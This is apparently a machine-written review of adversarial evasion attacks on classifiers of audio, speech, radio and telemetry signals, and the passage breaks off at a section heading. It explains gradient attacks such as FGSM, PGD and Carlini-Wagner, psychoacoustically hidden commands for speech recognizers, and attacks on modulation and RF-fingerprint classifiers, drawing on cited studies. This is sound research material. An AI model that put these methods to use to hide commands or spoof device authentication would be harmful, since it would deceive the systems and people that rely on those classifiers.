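# Adversarial evasion attacks on neural classifiers of spectrograms and time-series telemetry

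## Signals, classifiers and evasion attacks

An evasion attack changes the input of a trained machine-learning model to make the model give a wrong answer. Most research on such attacks concerns photographs, but many classifiers take time series, which are measurements ordered in time from one or more sensors. Neural networks identify sounds from a microphone, classify heartbeats in an electrocardiogram, recognize the modulation scheme of a radio transmission (the method by which the signal carries its data) and look for faults in the readings that machines report about themselves. An attacker adds a small signal, the perturbation δ, to the original input x. If δ stays within a stated limit and the model misclassifies x + δ, then x + δ is an adversarial example.

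### Four kinds of input

The simplest input is a sampled waveform. A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a recorder measures that voltage at regular intervals. At 16,000 measurements a second, one second of speech becomes a list of 16,000 numbers. An electrocardiogram is also a sampled waveform, measured at a slower rate.

At each instant, a digital radio receiver compares the incoming wave with two reference waves a quarter of a cycle apart and records how much of each is present. These two numbers, the in-phase part I and the quadrature part Q, determine the wave's amplitude, √(I² + Q²), and its phase. For example, a wave of amplitude 1 at a phase of 45 degrees gives the pair (0.71, 0.71). Quadrature phase shift keying, a modulation scheme widely used in mobile networks, sends two bits at a time by choosing among four phases, so the I/Q samples of a clean recording cluster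 around four points. A modulation classifier might take 1,024 such pairs as input and choose one scheme from a fixed list.

In *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that identifying a signal's modulation prepares the receiver for demodulation and helps operators trace interference. They say the task is hard because the signal arrives along several paths, which blurs it. Its timing, frequency and phase are also off by unknown amounts, and noise is added to it. The classifier has to give the same label under all of these distortions.

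A spectrogram is an array that shows how much energy a signal has at each frequency in each short stretch of time. The usual way to compute one is the short-time Fourier transform, in four steps:

1. Cut the waveform into short overlapping windows. For one second of speech at 16,000 samples a second, a common choice is windows of 400 samples (25 milliseconds), each starting 160 samples after the last. That gives 98 windows. A taper fades each window out at its edges.
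2. Take the Fourier transform of each window, which expresses the window as a sum of pure tones. Here it yields 201 frequencies, from 0 to 8,000 hertz in steps of 40.
3. Keep the magnitude of each tone and discard its phase.
4. Convert the magnitudes to decibels, 20 times their base-10 logarithm.

In symbols, with w for the taper, H for the step between windows and N for the window length, the transform of window m at frequency k is

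X(m, k) = Σₙ w(n) · x(n + mH) · e^(−2πikn/N), with n running from 0 to N − 1,

and the spectrogram holds 20 · log₁₀|X(m, k)|. The result is a 98-by-201 array that a network built for images can process as a picture. The logarithm has a side effect that matters for attacks. Raising a magnitude from 1 to 1.01 changes its cell by less than 0.1 dB. The same addition of 0.01 to a nearly silent cell of magnitude 0.001 changes it by about 21 dB.

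Telemetry is a time series that a device, network or machine reports about its own state. Every second, a server might report its power draw in watts, temperature in degrees and network throughput in megabits per second. Ten minutes of these readings form a 3-by-600 array. The channels have different units, and some are physically linked. For example, a processor that draws more power soon runs hotter.

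### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

All four inputs are arrays of numbers, and a neural classifier processes them in the same way. The classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters, θ. It computes one score per class, called a logit, and then applies softmax to turn the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability.

Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y) to measure how wrong the model's answer is when the correct label is y. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. A training algorithm computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts θ to reduce it.

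An attacker holds the model's parameters θ fixed, rather than adjusting them as in training, and computes how the loss changes with each element of the input x. These rates of change form the input gradient, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), an array of the same shape as x. A large positive entry at sample 300 means that a slight rise in that sample would raise the loss quickly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, can also compute the input gradient, using about as much computation as one training step.

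### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft revision that concentrates on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), keeps evasion and data poisoning among its keywords. The last finished edition, published under the same title in March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines both terms for classifiers and separates attacks first by when they happen.

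A classifier can be trained to detect worn bearings from recordings of their vibration. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a recording before the trained model classifies it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, and might add recordings of worn bearings to the training set under the label "healthy". A backdoor attack requires access both during and after training. The attacker adds a pattern, such as a faint tone, to some training recordings so that the model learns to associate the tone with "healthy", and later adds the same tone to a recording of a worn bearing.

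Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, require an adversarial example to resemble an original input. They therefore exclude audio that a phone takes for a spoken command but people do not hear as speech.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know that much, and researchers study this case mainly to see how a system performs against the strongest adversary. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each sample slightly and comparing the two scores. This takes two queries per sample, or 2,048 per gradient for a signal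 of 1,024 samples. Vassilev and colleagues report that newer query-based methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries in total. An attacker without query access can compute the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target.

Sources differ in how they label attacks between these extremes. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) classes attacks that read confidence scores as grey-box, whereas the NIST taxonomy counts them as black-box and reserves "grey-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

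An adaptive attack takes account of the defence it faces. For instance, if the defender filters every incoming signal, the attacker computes a perturbation that still works after filtering. The NIST taxonomy classifies adaptive attacks as white-box, because full knowledge of a system includes knowledge of its defences.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack on a modulation classifier succeeds if the model labels a four-phase signal as any other scheme. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the scheme the attacker chose in advance. This is harder, and the difficulty depends on which scheme is chosen. Carlini and Wagner therefore report targeted results for a random target, the easiest wrong class and the hardest wrong class.

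### How large a perturbation is

Researchers measure δ with a norm, a rule that assigns a single size to a list of n numbers. Two norms dominate. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one element:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

Engineers who work with signals prefer to compare powers. The average power of a signal is the mean of its squared samples, or ‖x‖₂²/n. The signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) divides the power of the signal by the power of the perturbation and expresses the result in decibels:

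SPR = 10 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂² / ‖δ‖₂²)

A higher SPR means a weaker perturbation, and each 10 dB increase cuts the perturbation's power relative to the signal by a factor of ten. The SPR expresses the perturbation's L2 norm relative to the signal's, on a logarithmic scale. An L-infinity limit also caps the power, because no element can contribute more than the square of the limit. A limit on power, however, can still allow a large change to a single element. A single click of size 0.32 has the same L2 norm as 1,024 changes of 0.01, but it is 32 times as large as any of them, and a listener or an engineer looking at a plot of the signal might well notice it.

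### Why small changes add up

The simplest classifier shows why a weak perturbation can matter. Suppose that a signal has 1,024 samples and an average power of 1, and that the model multiplies each sample by a weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄

The sign of the score determines the class. Suppose some weights are 0.1 and the rest are −0.1, and the attacker can change each sample by 0.01. The perturbation then has a power of 0.01² = 0.0001, and the SPR is 10 · log₁₀(1/0.0001) = 40 dB.

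To raise the score, the attacker adds 0.01 to each sample whose weight is positive and subtracts 0.01 from each sample whose weight is negative. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, so all 1,024 changes raise it by about 1.02. This is enough to change the class of a signal with a score of −0.8, but not one with a score of −3. Random noise of the same power, made of 0.01 changes with random signs, would typically shift the score by only about 0.03 because the contributions would mostly cancel.

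*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the general form of this argument. With n weights of average magnitude m and a limit of ε on each change, an attacker can shift the score by εmn. Lengthening the input raises n without changing the L-infinity norm. Ordinary scores also grow with length. For a signal whose samples are unrelated to the weights, the score's magnitude is typically about m√n, or 3.2 in the example. The ratio of the attacker's shift to this score grows in proportion to √n, so the attack gets stronger as inputs get longer, even though the SPR stays at 40 dB.

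### Methods for computing a perturbation

A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough distance its loss behaves almost as if it were, with the input gradient in the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every element moves up or down by exactly ε, except where the gradient is zero and the element doesn't change. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The method needs only one gradient computation. On a linear two-class model, no other perturbation within the limit increases the loss more. On a deep network, the gradient at x may not accurately predict how the loss changes over a step of size ε, so the method can miss a perturbation that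 would have worked.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, begin by specifying the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. A single step of size α is

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)))

where Π, the projection, returns the result to the nearest point of the allowed set. Under an L-infinity limit the projection simply clips each element of the total change to the range from −ε to ε. Under an L2 limit it shrinks a perturbation that has grown too long. The basic iterative method (BIM), a close variant, starts from x itself, whereas PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit, and the attacker can repeat it from several such points.

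Hill-climbing of this kind can get stuck at a local maximum, so Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at different points, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they did not rule out rare, isolated perturbations that gradient methods fail to find. They also used PGD for adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed examples with their correct labels.

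FGSM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and search for one that causes an error. Minimum-distortion attacks instead search for the smallest perturbation that produces a given wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the problem in this form and coined the term "adversarial examples". The requirement that the label must change is hard to optimise directly because labels change abruptly and provide no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty, the loss for the target class, and searched for the penalty weight that gave the smallest successful perturbation.

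Carlini and Wagner improved the penalty. In the version that Rosenberg and colleagues give, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖ₚ + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of fᵢ(x′) − fₜ(x′), −κ)

Here ‖δ‖ₚ is the perturbation's size in the attacker's chosen norm, fᵢ is the model's score for class i, and t is the target class. The penalty g falls as the target's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes. Once the target's score is higher by the margin κ, g stops falling, and the optimiser can lower the total only by shrinking δ. The constant c sets the balance between the penalty and the perturbation's size. The attack fails if c is too small, and the perturbation is larger than necessary if c is too large, so a binary search finds a value in between.

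Carlini and Wagner's careful choice of objective helped them defeat defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but theirs reached 100%. A successful attack sets an upper bound on a model's robustness, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak, so failed attacks alone are weak evidence for any defence.

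All of these methods compute a fresh perturbation for each input, which requires the attacker to have the input first. Someone who wants to disturb a live broadcast or a radio link often does not. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one fixed perturbation can fool an image classifier on most natural images. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), gives the definition as a pair of conditions, here with ρ for the share of inputs that the attacker wants to fool:

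‖δ‖ ≤ ε and P(f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)) ≥ ρ

The original algorithm goes through a collection of sample inputs. Whenever the current δ fails on one of them, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would carry that input across the decision boundary, adds that change to δ and projects the sum back within the limit. Several passes over the collection raise the success rate. Like a backdoor pattern, the finished perturbation is a fixed addition that works on many inputs, but it exploits a weakness the model learned from training data that nobody tampered with.

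### What image research had shown by 2015

PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and universal perturbations all date from 2016 or later. In 2015 researchers had the minimum-distortion search, FGSM and results on images. Szegedy and colleagues had found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, whereas the classifier still got 51% of the digits right when random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable.

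Goodfellow and colleagues then showed that the computationally intensive search was unnecessary. On the digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. On small colour photographs, ε = 0.1 gave an error rate of 87%. A limit of 0.25 is large for a photograph, but less so for the digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Both groups also found that examples computed on one network often fooled another.

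Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples were rare pockets in the input space that random sampling seldom hits. Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed them to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, using the argument in the worked example. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes both accounts and a later third one, in which models rely on features that do predict the label but that small changes can reverse. The linear account gives the clearest prediction for signals. It doesn't depend on the inputs being images, so a network that reads long waveforms should be just as vulnerable.

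The experiments could not confirm that, because all of them used images. A stored image also gives the attacker an advantage that a signal may not. In the worked example, each change of 0.01 has to be multiplied by the weight for which the attacker chose its sign. Editing a file guarantees this, but a loudspeaker or radio channel delays and filters the signal. If the perturbation arrives a few samples late, its signs may no longer match those of the weights, and the shift of 1.02 could shrink towards the 0.03 produced by random noise.

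Many signal classifiers train on noisy recordings, but results on images suggest that this does not protect them from evasion attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack, FGSM still caused error rates of 86% and 90%, about the same as without the noise.

Researchers had not even settled what counted as a "small" change. Image researchers could judge changes by eye and use norms as a rough proxy for what people notice, but no one looks at I/Q samples, and Carlini and Wagner accepted that each domain needs its own distance measure. Some changes, however small, also make the input invalid. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that an attacker can recolour any pixel and still have a valid picture, while an altered network packet may no longer be valid. A temperature reading that falls while the power draw rises could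 similarly reveal an attack, whatever the norm of the change.

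## Spectrogram classifiers and the return to playable sound, 2015 to 2026

*Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) applied the image attacks to networks that classify music by genre. These networks take spectrogram magnitudes as input, so a gradient step can change each cell just as Szegedy and colleagues had changed each pixel. But an attacker can play or upload only a waveform, from which the classifier computes the spectrogram. The attacker therefore needs a sound whose spectrogram matches the altered one, and usually no such sound exists.

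### Why most altered spectrograms belong to no waveform

A signal of 16,384 samples, divided into 1,024-sample windows that start 256 samples apart, has a spectrogram of 61 windows with 513 magnitudes each, or 31,293 numbers in all. An attacker who edits these magnitudes directly can move the array in 31,293 independent directions, but changes to the waveform can move it in at most 16,384. Almost every array near the original therefore has no waveform that produces it.

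Some arrays are not the spectrogram of any sound, because the windows overlap. Away from the ends of the signal, each sample falls in four windows. No sound has a spectrogram with one loud frame in the middle and silence everywhere else, because the samples that make one window loud also fall in its neighbours. *Explicit consistency constraints for STFT spectrograms and their application to phase reconstruction* (Le Roux, Ono and Sagayama, 2008) calls a spectrogram consistent if it is the transform of a real signal, and derives the constraints that its complex values must satisfy.

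Changing one magnitude in a spectrogram can produce a set of magnitudes that no waveform has. For example, the waveform (1, 2, 3) can be split into two overlapping windows, (1, 2) and (2, 3), without a taper. The Fourier transform of two samples is their sum and their difference, so the magnitudes are 3 and 1 for the first window and 5 and 1 for the second. If an attacker raises the 5 to 5.2, the second window requires samples of sizes 2.1 and 3.1, while the first still requires sizes 1 and 2, in either order. The middle sample belongs to both windows and cannot satisfy both, so no waveform has these magnitudes.

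Kereliuk and colleagues used a longer step of half a window, so every 512 new samples add 513 magnitudes, almost one per sample. But neighbouring windows still share half their samples, so the attacker cannot adjust the cells of one window independently of those in the next.

### Griffin-Lim reconstruction

The spectrogram also lacks the phases, which determine how the tones in overlapping windows line up. With the wrong phases, tones that should reinforce each other partly cancel. The usual remedy is the Griffin-Lim algorithm of 1984, which Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm* presents as a tool for speech processing that changes the magnitudes and leaves the phases noisy or missing. It works as follows:

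1. Give every target magnitude a phase, usually a random one.
2. Apply the inverse Fourier transform to each window and merge the overlapping pieces into one waveform.
3. Compute the short-time Fourier transform of that waveform. The result is consistent, but its magnitudes no longer quite match the targets.
4. Keep the new phases, put the target magnitudes back and return to step 2.

The loop stops when the waveform settles. *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012) notes that each pass lowers the mismatch between the magnitudes, but shows that the algorithm often fails to recover a signal even from its true spectrogram, because it can get stuck in a local minimum. Speech rebuilt this way can have extra reverberation and a hollow "phasiness", according to *Phase reconstruction from amplitude spectrograms based on von-Mises-distribution deep neural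 network* (2018). *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) points out that for artificially created spectrograms, such as an attacker's, the loop may never produce good audio, however long it runs.

Unlike a speech engineer, an attacker has the original recording and therefore nearly correct phases. Kereliuk and colleagues started from those phases and found that a single pass was enough in practice.

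In the three-sample example, the phase of each value is only a plus or minus sign. With the original signs, the first window gives (1, 2) and the second gives (2.1, 3.1). Averaging the two values for the middle sample, 2 and 2.1, produces the waveform (1, 2.05, 3.1), whose magnitudes are 3.05, 1.05, 5.15 and 1.05. The attacker wanted to raise one cell by 0.2, but that cell rises by only 0.15, and the other three rise by 0.05 each. More passes would not help, because the signs stay the same.

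Reconstruction thus weakens a perturbation and spreads it into cells the attacker did not choose, so an array that fools the network may no longer do so after conversion to sound. Kereliuk and colleagues therefore included reconstruction in each iteration of the attack. An iteration takes a gradient step towards the desired genre, sets negative magnitudes to zero, makes one Griffin-Lim pass and, if the perturbation has grown too large, pulls the result back towards the original. The attack ends when the network gives the desired genre an average probability of at least 0.9, or after 100 iterations.

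### What the first music attacks achieved

The first target was a network that classified single 46-millisecond frames. A random forest then combined the network's internal activations over five-second stretches and chose the genre by vote. The attacker knew about the network but not the random forest, and drew a desired label at random for each of 290 excerpts from GTZAN, a standard ten-genre collection. Accuracy fell from 49% to chance level at an average SPR of 23 dB, measured on spectrogram magnitudes rather than samples.

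A convolutional network that looked at 2.35 seconds of Latin music at a time was harder to fool. The same attack lowered its accuracy from 63% to 41%, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 16 dB. Another test counted any wrong answer as a success and put no limit on the size of the perturbation. The single-frame network's accuracy fell from 63% to 3% at 37.8 dB, while the convolutional network's fell to 21% at 9.6 dB. Relative to the music, the perturbations against the convolutional network had more than 600 times as much power as those against the single-frame network. Part of that gap may be because the attack got stuck, since the convolutional network still classified a fifth of the recordings correctly even with no limit on the perturbation. Retraining on single-step adversarial examples gave almost no protection. Under the same attack, the retrained single-frame network had an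 accuracy of 6% and the retrained convolutional network 21%.

Kereliuk and colleagues could hear the perturbations, which set their results apart from the image work. But the distortion was minor and did not change the pitch, rhythm, lyrics or instruments of each piece. Their attacks could usually get the same recording classified as any of the ten genres.

### Gradients through the transform

An attacker can avoid reconstruction by changing the waveform's samples directly. Every waveform has a consistent spectrogram, so the attacker does not have to enforce consistency. The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to each sample, which can be computed with the chain rule because every step from waveform to spectrogram is differentiable, except where a magnitude is exactly zero.

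Write G(m, k) for the gradient of the loss with respect to the magnitude in window m at frequency k, and φ(m, k) for the phase of that cell in the current waveform. With w for the taper (zero outside the window), H for the step and N for the window length, the gradient for sample j is

∂L/∂x(j) = Σₘ Σₖ G(m, k) · w(j − mH) · cos(2πk(j − mH)/N + φ(m, k)).

Each cell contributes a short burst of a tone at its own frequency, scaled by how much the loss depends on that cell and aligned with the phase already in the recording. The bursts add up to one change to the waveform. If the network takes decibels instead of plain magnitudes, each term is multiplied by about 8.7/|X(m, k)|, which explains why nearly silent cells are so sensitive.

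*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used gradients of this kind to attack DeepSpeech, a network that transcribes speech. DeepSpeech first computes a mel-frequency cepstrum, a compressed form of the spectrogram that groups frequencies into bands spaced roughly as people hear pitch. Earlier researchers had struggled to optimise through this step, and the best previous targeted attack could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original.

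Transcription also needs a different loss from classification. DeepSpeech outputs a probability for every character in each of 50 frames a second, and a phrase can be spread over those frames in many ways. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss adds up the probabilities of all the ways that yield the target phrase and takes the negative logarithm of the total. Carlini and Wagner minimised

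‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC-Loss(x + δ, t)

for a target phrase t, under a cap on the loudest sample of δ. Whenever they found a solution they lowered the cap and continued, until the attack no longer succeeded.

They took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong phrases at random for each. The attack produced an exact transcription of the wrong phrase for every pair. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 dB below the speech's peak, about the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. This figure compares peaks, so it is not an SPR. A refined loss lowered the average to 38 dB below the speech, but guaranteed success only against a simple decoder that takes the most likely character in each frame. They also made five-second clips of classical music transcribe as speech, using a louder perturbation that peaked 20 dB below the music. Each example took about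 an hour on one graphics processor.

### Limits based on human hearing

A cap on a perturbation's loudest sample applies equally to every frequency and moment, although people hear some changes more easily than others. A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called frequency masking. MP3 encoders use a model of hearing that includes this effect to discard detail listeners would not notice, and an attacker can use the same model to find where a perturbation would be masked.

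In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used the MP3 thresholds to guide how much energy they added in each window and frequency band. Like Carlini and Wagner, they computed gradients back to the raw audio. They attacked Kaldi, a speech recognizer popular with researchers. Up to 98% of attacks succeeded, and altering a ten-second recording took less than two minutes. Listeners who transcribed the altered recordings wrote down the original words and never the hidden command.

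Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, wrote the hearing model into the loss. For each window of the original recording they first compute a masking threshold:

1. Find the maskers, which are local peaks in the spectrum that are loud enough to hear in silence and louder than anything else close by on a hearing-based frequency scale.
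2. Estimate how far each masker raises the hearing threshold at the frequencies around it.
3. Combine these curves with the threshold in quiet to obtain one limit, θₓ(k), for each frequency k.

If p(k) is the perturbation's level in decibels at frequency k, on the same scale, the attack minimises

L(f(x + δ), y) + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θₓ(k), 0),

where L is the recognizer's loss for the target phrase y. A perturbation at 46 dB where the threshold is 40 dB adds 6 to the sum, and one at 35 dB adds nothing. The perturbation can therefore be quite strong, with a low SPR, as long as the recording covers it.

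Minimising both terms from the start worked badly because it is hard to push a large perturbation below the threshold and fool the network at once. Qin and colleagues instead start with a small perturbation that fools the recognizer within an ordinary L-infinity limit. They then drop that limit and use the masking term to reshape the perturbation, raising α while the attack succeeds and lowering it when the attack fails. All their attacks on Lingvo, a more modern recognizer than DeepSpeech, produced the target sentence, and a listening study supported their claim that the changes were effectively imperceptible.

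Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked four networks that remove noise from speech and made the output of all four unintelligible. They lowered every masking threshold by 12 dB because people in earlier studies could still detect masked perturbations. As the projection after each PGD gradient step, they clip the magnitude of every cell in the perturbation's transform to the threshold and keep its phase. In a comparison test, audio experts generally could not pick out the attacked recordings, though results varied between people and samples. Clipping each cell separately brings back a milder form of the consistency problem, because the clipped array may not be the transform of any waveform, and the waveform built from it can exceed the threshold in some cells.

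### From the file to the loudspeaker

All these attacks produce a playable waveform, but playback changes the sound. The loudspeaker alters its frequency balance, the room adds echoes and the microphone adds noise. Carlini and Wagner passed their files directly to the recognizer and left playback for later work.

Qin and colleagues simulated a room using its impulse response, the echoes that a single click would produce there. They convolved the altered recording with that response before passing it to the recognizer. At each gradient step they drew a new room at random, so that the perturbation had to work across many rooms. In a final stage they accepted a perturbation only if it succeeded in every room of a random batch. The attack worked with simulated echoes, but they acknowledge that they did not fully reach the goal of an attack that works over the air. A perturbation that works in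 more rooms also has to be louder.

They describe a rival attack by Yakura and Sakuma that did work through a real loudspeaker and microphone. It hid phrases of two or three words, and in one case the perturbation was larger than the original audio. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, tried to reduce this conflict by using the hearing model and simulated rooms from the first step of the search, instead of finding a working perturbation first and then refining it. They tested the result both over the air and in simulation.

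### Waveform models and spectrogram models compared

Some classifiers take raw samples and learn their own filters, while others take a spectrogram that an engineer chose. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) provides some of the cleanest evidence on which are easier to fool, although it covers only five networks. All five sort short recordings into 41 classes, such as instruments and household noises. Four take mel spectrograms, which group frequencies into bands based on human hearing, and one takes the waveform.

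Subramanian and colleagues attacked 246 recordings, six from each class. At an SPR of 20 dB, white noise changed the label in 21% of cases and FGSM in 31%. The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool succeeded on at least 98% of the recordings for every network, with far weaker perturbations (average SPRs between 42 and 56 dB). DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest decision boundary. The new labels did not reflect acoustic similarity. DeepFool's most common wrong label was "tearing", and changing a cello's label to violin was no easier than changing it to drum.

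Two of the networks had nearly the same architecture and differed mainly in their input. DeepFool fooled the spectrogram version at 55 dB and the waveform version at 42 dB, and the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled them at 56 and 46 dB respectively. Fooling the waveform version therefore took perturbations with roughly 10 to 23 times as much power. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that waveform models might be more robust, though a single pair of networks supports little more than that suggestion.

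Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022), in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, asked which kind of spectrogram is most robust. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, on three collections of everyday sounds, the largest with 8,732 clips of sirens, drilling and other city noise. For each collection they compared ordinary Fourier spectrograms, mel-frequency cepstra and wavelet spectrograms, which use short wave shapes of varying length in place of fixed windows. They then ran six attacks, including FGSM, two forms of BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

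The attacks fooled models using each of the three inputs. All but one of the scores in the main comparison exceeded 0.9, on a scale where 1 is complete success for the attacker. Wavelet models were slightly harder to fool, and attacking them took more computation. On the smallest collection, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 4,205 to 4,439 gradient computations against wavelet models and 1,149 to 2,008 against models using the other two inputs. An attacker with a graphics processor can compute a few thousand gradients with little difficulty.

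Esmaeilpour and colleagues also report that more accurate models were easier to fool. This holds for many of the settings they tried within one kind of spectrogram, but not across kinds, because the wavelet models were the most accurate on all three collections and also the hardest to attack.

A larger problem is that Esmaeilpour and colleagues let the attacker edit the spectrogram itself. They justified this by calling spectrograms and waveforms "bijectively convertible", meaning that each determines the other exactly. This is wrong for magnitude spectrograms, because a waveform and its upside-down copy have the same magnitudes, and the array in the three-sample example matches no waveform. Their scores therefore apply to an attacker who can alter data between the transform and the network. An attacker limited to a loudspeaker, or even to a sound file, may succeed much less often.

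They also attacked a few waveform networks, reducing performance by 30% on average. Multiplying an attacked waveform by a small random factor restored the correct label. Because a change in volume can undo these perturbations, they would be unlikely to work when played in a room.

In the broadest comparison, *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025) tested six deepfake speech detectors that take waveforms and six that take spectrograms. They trained all twelve on three collections of real and synthetic speech, then tested them on those three and two more. Their main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine recording. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a detector that scores below 0.5 tends to rank genuine speech as more suspicious than fakes.

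| Attack | Waveform detectors, mean AUC | Spectrogram detectors, mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| FGSM | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DeepFool | 0.55 | 0.37 |

PGD did much more damage to the waveform detectors, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool did more to the spectrogram detectors, and FGSM left the two groups with similar scores, so the benchmark does not show either kind to be more fragile. Simple edits that require no gradients also defeated many detectors. Added noise, filtering, pitch shifts and coarser rounding of the samples left the spectrogram group with averages of 0.43 to 0.50 and the waveform group with 0.52 to 0.60.

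Some of the spectrogram results also look unreliable. On ASVspoof 2024, one of the five collections, each spectrogram detector has exactly the same score under all four gradient attacks. The AUCs for one detector, CQTNet, also equal the group's averages for every collection and attack. Independent measurements would be unlikely to produce either pattern. Leaving out ASVspoof 2024 does not settle the comparison, because the spectrogram detectors then average higher under PGD (about 0.38 against 0.10) and the waveform detectors average higher under DeepFool (about 0.62 against 0.40).

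AUC is also poorly suited to attacks that minimize the perturbation. DeepFool stops soon after the label changes, so an attacked fake may land just on the "genuine" side of the threshold and still rank as more suspicious than most real speech. PGD uses the full perturbation it is allowed and can push the score much further. A waveform detector with an AUC of 0.55 under DeepFool may therefore be no more robust than one with 0.09 under PGD. A fairer test would compute both kinds of attack on the waveform and compare the SPR at which each detector fails, as Subramanian and colleagues did for their two networks.

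## Radio signal classifiers attacked in simulation, 2018 to 2026

Most radio classifiers take I/Q samples rather than spectrograms, so an attacker changes the waveform directly and the consistency problem doesn't arise. But in many attacks, the intended receiver must still be able to decode the data the signal carries.

### What radio classifiers are for

A receiver on a radio link has the sender's modulation scheme in advance, but an outsider has to identify it before recovering any data. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, describe an eavesdropper who detects a transmission, isolates it in time and frequency, and then runs a modulation classifier on it. Radios that share a band can also use modulation classifiers to learn who else is transmitting, and regulators can use them to find illegal transmitters.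 *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) describes two uses of attacks on these classifiers. A jammer could transmit perturbations to disrupt a receiver in a civilian network, and a military sender could use them to hide its modulation from an opponent.

A fingerprint classifier identifies an individual transmitter by how its hardware distorts the transmitted wave. Two radios of the same model produce different distortions because their oscillators, mixers and amplifiers differ slightly. These distortions do not affect the data. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, present fingerprinting as a lightweight way to authenticate small connected devices. An attacker who fools the classifier may be able to pass as an authorized device.

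### The first attacks on a modulation classifier

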